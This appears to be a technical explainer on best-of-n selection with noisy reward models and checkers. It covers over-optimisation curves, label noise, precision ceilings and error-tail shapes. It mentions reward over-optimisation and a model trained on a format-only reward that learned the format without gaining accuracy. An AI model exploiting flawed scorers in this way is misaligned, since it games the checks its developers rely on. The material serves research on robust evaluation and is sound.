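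Suppose one answer in a thousand contains something that makes the scorer rate it extremely highly, whatever its quality. With 16 candidates, only 1.6% of prompts have such an answer, so the expected gain barely changes. With 4,096 candidates, 98% of prompts have at least one, so the scorer nearly always picks an answer of average quality and almost the whole gain disappears. These rare answers would barely change the rank correlation across the pool, so the developer could not detect the problem from it.

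## Best-of-n experiments with noisy labels and imperfect scorers

The normal model predicts that adding candidates always helps, though by less each time. But in several experiments with large n, the selected answers got worse once n passed a certain size. Wrong preference labels can cancel out across the thousands of pairs used to train the reward model, but during selection a single answer can be chosen because its score is much too high.

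### Rising and falling true reward

Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters, because having people rate thousands of answers to every prompt would cost too much. They treated this model's scores as the true reward. The model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these labels. They then used the smaller models to select answers and checked the true reward of each selected answer.

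True reward rose at first and then fell as n grew. The curves fit the formula

true reward = d × (α − β × d), where d = √(ln n − (n − 1)/n)

Here d measures how strongly the selection favours high scores. It is 1.4 for 16 candidates, 2.4 for 1,000 and 3.2 for 60,000. The curve's initial slope is α, and β sets how quickly it bends down. True reward peaks at d = α/(2β), and at twice that value the selected candidate is no better than a random one. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using results for up to 1,000 candidates, then tested its predictions for up to 60,000.

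In the normal model, β would be close to zero. The expected maximum of n normal scores is about 1.3 times d throughout this range, so the expected gain is nearly linear in d. The gain cannot fall as d increases, because expected true quality always rises with the score in that model.

The large model always preferred the answer it scored higher, so wrong labels did not cause the fall. Gao and colleagues mainly attribute it to selection picking out answers unlike those in the training data. If longer answers were always better in training, for example, a reward model may keep rewarding length beyond the point where it helps. Consistent with this, β was smaller for larger reward models. More data also helped, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons improved the results substantially, but repeating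 the same ones four times made no difference.

### Flipped training labels and ensembles

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) ran an early test with wrong labels in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*. They used a 7-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard and trained much smaller ones on which answer it preferred in each of 46,000 pairs. In one version, they flipped 25% of the labels. They then selected from up to 12,500 candidates per prompt.

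They chose to flip 25% of labels because human raters often disagree on about that share of pairs. But when raters disagree on 25% of pairs, only about 15% to 18% of labels are wrong. Flipping 25% at random corresponds to raters who agree on 62.5% of pairs, so the test had more label noise than intended, though still within the range of real datasets.

Coste and colleagues trained five reward models on the same labels, with different random starting points and data orders, and combined their scores by taking the average, the lowest, or the average minus a penalty for disagreement. With reward models of 44 million parameters, the ensembles' picks from 12,500 candidates scored up to about 30% higher than a single model's without label noise, and up to about 75% higher with it. Part of this advantage may come from the large n, at which the scores of a single model's picks could already have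 peaked and begun to fall.

With noisy labels, selecting by the average score still led to over-optimisation, meaning that true reward fell as n grew. True reward did not fall under the two cautious rules. For example, if all five models score one answer 2 and score another 1, 1, 1, 1 and 9, the second answer wins on the average, by 2.6 to 2, because one model greatly overrates it. It loses under either cautious rule. No rule of this kind can detect an error that all five models make equally.

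A larger experiment suggests that random label errors need not change the overall relationship between data, selection and reward. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, used a gold model with 70 billion parameters to label up to 300,000 pairs, and trained reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. In the noisy version, they drew the labels from the Bradley–Terry model, so a label was more likely to be wrong when two answers were close in quality. With and without noise, the gain was roughly proportional to

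√(the smaller of ln M and K)

M is the number of training comparisons, and K measures how far selection moves from the original distribution of answers. For best-of-n, K is the quantity under the square root in Gao and colleagues' d, or roughly ln n − 1. The gain therefore stops growing with n once the training data limit it.

Aouad and colleagues derive this limit from a simple model in which each answer's quality is an independent normal draw. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers and give a scorer no information about the others. At best, the scorer picks the highest-quality answer among those compared, and the expected quality of that answer grows only with √(ln M). Going from 30,000 to 300,000 comparisons raises √(ln M) by 11%. Random label errors don't change this growth rate, because they average out when each answer is compared with many others. The derivation ignores the fact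 that real reward models also learn features that apply to unseen answers, but the formula still explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the results.

### Flipped verdicts at selection

Random errors do far more damage when they occur during selection. In *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs*, Hou (2026) used a 1-billion-parameter language model to generate 32 answers to each of 512 school mathematics problems. A program checked each answer against the known solution, and Hou flipped some of its verdicts at random. In a separate experiment, Hou used the same degraded checker to supply the reward for training the model.

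| Checker | Best-of-32 accuracy | Share of selection gain kept | Share of training gain kept, two runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 77% | 100% | 100% (one run) |
| 10% of verdicts flipped | 53% | 57% | 91%, 106% |
| 30% flipped | 29% | 14% | 61%, 83% |
| 50% flipped | 21% | 0% | Not tested |
| Checks format only | 21% | 1% | 30%, 16% |

A checker with half of its verdicts flipped did no better than a random pick, which was right 20.9% of the time. The perfect checker reached 77%, the share of problems with at least one correct answer among the 32. Choosing the most common answer, which needs no checker, gave 45.5%. A checker with 10% of its verdicts flipped beat this, but one with 30% flipped did worse.

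Training with the perfect checker raised accuracy on a separate test set from 18.3% to 44.4%. With 10% of verdicts flipped, two runs reached 42.1% and 45.9%, which is no measurable loss. Correct answers then receive an average reward of 0.9 and wrong ones 0.1, so training still favours correct answers. The training method also compares each reward with others in a group of eight answers and rescales the differences, which largely makes up for the smaller gap between correct and wrong answers. The remaining noise averages out over thousands of answers in training, whereas selection relies on the 32 verdicts for a single problem.

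Training was much less robust to a checker that measured the wrong thing. When the reward depended only on format, the model learned to use the right format 97% of the time but gained little accuracy.

These results come from one small model and one kind of task. Only one training run used the perfect checker, and Hou measured the effect of 30% flips on a different set of problems at an earlier stage of training. Still, at a 10% flip rate, the difference between selection and training is far larger than the difference between the two training runs.

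### The precision ceiling for right-or-wrong answers

An accept-or-reject checker faces a limit that does not exist in the normal model. Suppose a share p of candidates is correct, and the checker accepts correct answers with probability t and wrong ones with probability f. The system then submits one of the accepted answers at random. The probability that an accepted answer is correct, called the checker's precision, is

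precision = p·t / (p·t + (1 − p)·f)

Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, shows that the probability of submitting a correct answer is the precision multiplied by the probability that the checker accepts at least one candidate:

accuracy = precision × [1 − (1 − s)ⁿ], where s = p·t + (1 − p)·f

As n grows, the bracketed term approaches 1 and accuracy approaches the checker's precision. Sampling more candidates increases the number of correct answers and the number of wrongly accepted ones in the same proportion, and the checker cannot distinguish between them.

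Suppose 20% of candidates are correct, and the checker accepts 90% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones. Out of 100 candidates, it accepts 18 correct answers and 8 wrong ones on average, so its precision is 18/26, or 69%. Accuracy is 18% with one candidate, 48% with four and 69% with 16, and it would still be 69% with a million. A perfect checker would reach 97% with 16 candidates.

In *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models*, Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) argue that accepting wrong answers is much worse than rejecting correct ones. They prove that a checker that never accepts a wrong answer eventually reaches 100% accuracy, however many correct ones it misses. If it accepts some wrong answers, the ceiling depends on f/t, the rate at which it accepts wrong answers divided by the rate at which it accepts correct ones, so missing correct answers lowers the ceiling too. In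 the example, accepting either half as many correct answers or twice as many wrong ones would lower the ceiling to 53%.

Many real checkers accept a large share of wrong work. Agrawal and colleagues list error rates for five models that judge individual steps of a mathematical solution. Qwen-PRM-7B accepts 95% of correct steps but also 69% of wrong ones. GenPRM-7B accepts only 52% of correct steps, but only 26% of wrong ones. If half of the candidate steps were correct, the accuracy of the selected steps could reach at most 58% with Qwen-PRM-7B and 67% with GenPRM-7B.

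### Hard problems and stronger models

The ceiling has to be calculated separately for each problem, because precision depends on the share of correct candidates. Suppose 38% of candidates are correct on half of the problems and 2% on the other half. The average is still 20%, but the example checker's ceiling is 85% on the easy problems and 16% on the hard ones, or 50% overall instead of 69%. This probably explains why Hou's checker with 10% of verdicts flipped reached only 53%, whereas the formula gives about 70% if every problem has the average share of correct answers.

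Human checks confirm that accepted answers to harder problems are more often wrong. In *Mining or Synthesis?*, Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026) grouped mathematics problems by how many attempts a model needed to produce at least one answer that an automatic verifier accepted and one that it rejected. Human experts then re-examined a random sample of the accepted answers and judged 28% wrong for problems that took two attempts, 35% for three or four, and 49% for five to eight. Two language models also checked accepted answers, but found only about a quarter to a half as many errors as the experts did.

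A checker's error rate also depends on which model produced the answers. Iyengar compared standard tests for short programs with a more thorough set. The standard tests had accepted about 1.5% of the Vicuna-7B programs that the thorough tests rejected, but 31% of the rejected programs from GPT-4o, a much stronger model. A stronger model writes more correct programs, which raises precision, so the ceiling may still rise. But a developer who changes the model must measure the checker's error rates again.

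### When repeated checks help

If a checker's errors are random and independent each time, repeating the check raises the ceiling. In the example, a majority vote over three checks accepts 97.2% of correct answers and 2.8% of wrong ones, which raises the ceiling from 69% to 90%.

Repeating the check doesn't help if it always returns the same verdict on the same answer. This was true of Hou's flipped verdicts, which were chosen by a fixed calculation on the answer's text. The flips were random across answers, but repeating the check on one answer would not have averaged them out.

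Between these extremes, some wrong answers pass most checks but not all. Iyengar gives an example where 40% of candidates are correct. The checker always accepts 90% of the correct answers and never accepts the rest. It has a 75% chance of accepting each of 60% of the wrong answers, and a 5% chance of accepting each of the others. A single check gives a ceiling of 56%. A majority vote over many checks accepts all the wrong answers that usually pass and none of the others, which lowers the ceiling to 50%. In general, repeated checks lower the ceiling if they raise the acceptance rate of wrong answers by a larger factor than that of correct ones.

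Iyengar tested this with verdicts from eight language models on answers to two sets of questions. Each check used the verdict of one of the eight models, chosen at random. On competition mathematics, using nine checks instead of one raised the acceptance rate from 50.7% to 53.4% for wrong answers and from 93.1% to 95.5% for correct ones. Final accuracy hardly changed. About a third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight judges, so further checks mostly repeated the same mistakes.

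On graduate-level science questions, nine checks reduced the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter and raised the acceptance of correct ones by 7%. Final accuracy rose by 1.2 percentage points with four candidate answers and by 4.8 points with 64.

### Why the highest scores matter most

When a scorer gives graded scores, the accuracy of the selected answers can exceed the scorer's average precision if the highest-scoring answers are the most reliable. As n grows, the result depends on the share of correct answers at the top of the score range. In Iyengar's data, picking the answer with the highest combined score from many scorers gave 86% to 93% on the mathematics problems, compared with about 81% for accept-or-reject judges. On the science questions, the same method gave about 43%, compared with 46% to 49% for a single accept-or-reject check.

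In *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026) model selection as a comparison between the highest-scoring correct answer and the highest-scoring wrong one. If both groups have normally distributed scores, going from one candidate to two raises accuracy whenever correct answers have the higher average. With very many candidates, the selected answer comes from the group with the more widely spread scores, even if its average is lower. Accuracy can therefore rise at first and then fall towards zero when wrong answers have the lower average but the wider spread.

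They estimate roughly where the highest wrong score catches up with the highest correct one:

n* = exp[(difference in means)² / (2 × (difference in standard deviations)²)]

Suppose two scorers both rate correct answers one point higher than wrong ones on average, and the scores of correct answers have a standard deviation of 0.8. n* is about 23 for a scorer whose wrong-answer scores have a standard deviation of 1.2, but about 270,000 if that standard deviation is 1.0. An ordinary test would show little difference between the two scorers, which would rank a correct answer above a wrong one 76% and 78% of the time, respectively.

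Yano and colleagues used six reward models to score sets of 10,000 answers, covering 2,878 pairings of a problem with a language model. The problems came from mathematics, formal proof and programming. Correct answers had higher average scores, but the scores of wrong answers often varied more. As the number of candidates grew, accuracy fell in some settings and kept improving or levelled off in others.

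They also tested a rule that stops generating candidates once n* has passed. Correctness labels aren't available in deployment, so the rule fits two overlapping normal curves to the scores and treats the one with the higher mean as representing correct answers. For one reward model especially prone to falling accuracy, the rule improved results on the datasets where accuracy fell and used fewer candidates. It gave no benefit where accuracy was still rising.

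### How the shape of the errors decides the outcome

In *Whether or Where?*, Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) studied how an answer's true quality varies with its rank by score. With 64 candidates, nearly half of the selected answers come from the top 1% of scores, so scoring errors confined to that 1% can decide the outcome while barely affecting average accuracy. They prove that adding candidates can make the selected answers worse only if expected quality falls somewhere as the score rises.

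When scoring errors are unrelated to quality, the result of best-of-n selection depends on how quickly large errors become rare. An extreme score means that the answer is very good, the error is very large, or both. If errors are normal with a standard deviation of 1, an error of 6 is only 0.4% as likely as an error of 5, so an extreme score is usually due at least partly to high quality. The selected answer then keeps improving towards the best possible one as n grows.

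The tails of a Laplace distribution shrink more slowly. An error of 6 is 37% as likely as an error of 5, and an error of 51 is still 37% as likely as one of 50, so the gain levels off, as with the exponential errors described earlier. With a heavy-tailed distribution such as Student's t with three degrees of freedom, an error of 51 is 92% as likely as one of 50. An extreme score is then almost no evidence of quality, and with enough candidates the pick is no better than a random one.

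Gui and colleagues checked these predictions in simulations with up to 512 candidates. They tested six levels of correlation between score and quality. With the heaviest-tailed errors, quality rose and then fell at every level as the number of candidates grew. A higher correlation delayed and reduced the fall but did not prevent it.

Selection can do worse than a random pick if bad answers have the most variable errors, even when all the errors are normally distributed. In one simulation where such errors caused the quality of the selected answers to fall, the scorer still ranked 83% of pairs correctly. Errors of this kind may help explain Gao and colleagues' curves, whose formula eventually drops below the quality of a random pick. None of the three kinds of error above could cause that drop if the errors were unrelated to quality.

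On real data, Gui and colleagues found few failures. They tested 13 reward models on five tasks, 65 combinations in all, using a public benchmark with 32 answers per prompt. The top-scoring eighth of answers was correct less often than the average answer in only six combinations, all of which involved writing programs. With Eurus-RM-7B, accuracy was highest at two candidates and fell by 5.9 percentage points by 32. Three other reward models lowered accuracy as soon as there was more than one candidate, with losses of 7.6 to 17.1 points.

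Gui and colleagues then used half of the data to choose a maximum number of candidates for each combination that seemed at risk, and tested these limits on the other half. In the six problem cases, the limits raised accuracy by an average of 9.2 points compared with always using 32 candidates. Their measure of the top scores was about as good as ordinary ranking accuracy at identifying the cases where a limit would help. The two measures can disagree in theory, as the example with n* shows, but here the reward models with unreliable top scores were mostly poor at ranking answers in general.

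The lower number of failures in this study doesn't contradict the results of Yano and colleagues, who used 10,000 answers per problem instead of 32. Rare scoring errors that hardly matter with 32 candidates can dominate selection with thousands, so a developer who plans to use 1,000 candidates has to test the scorer with about that many.
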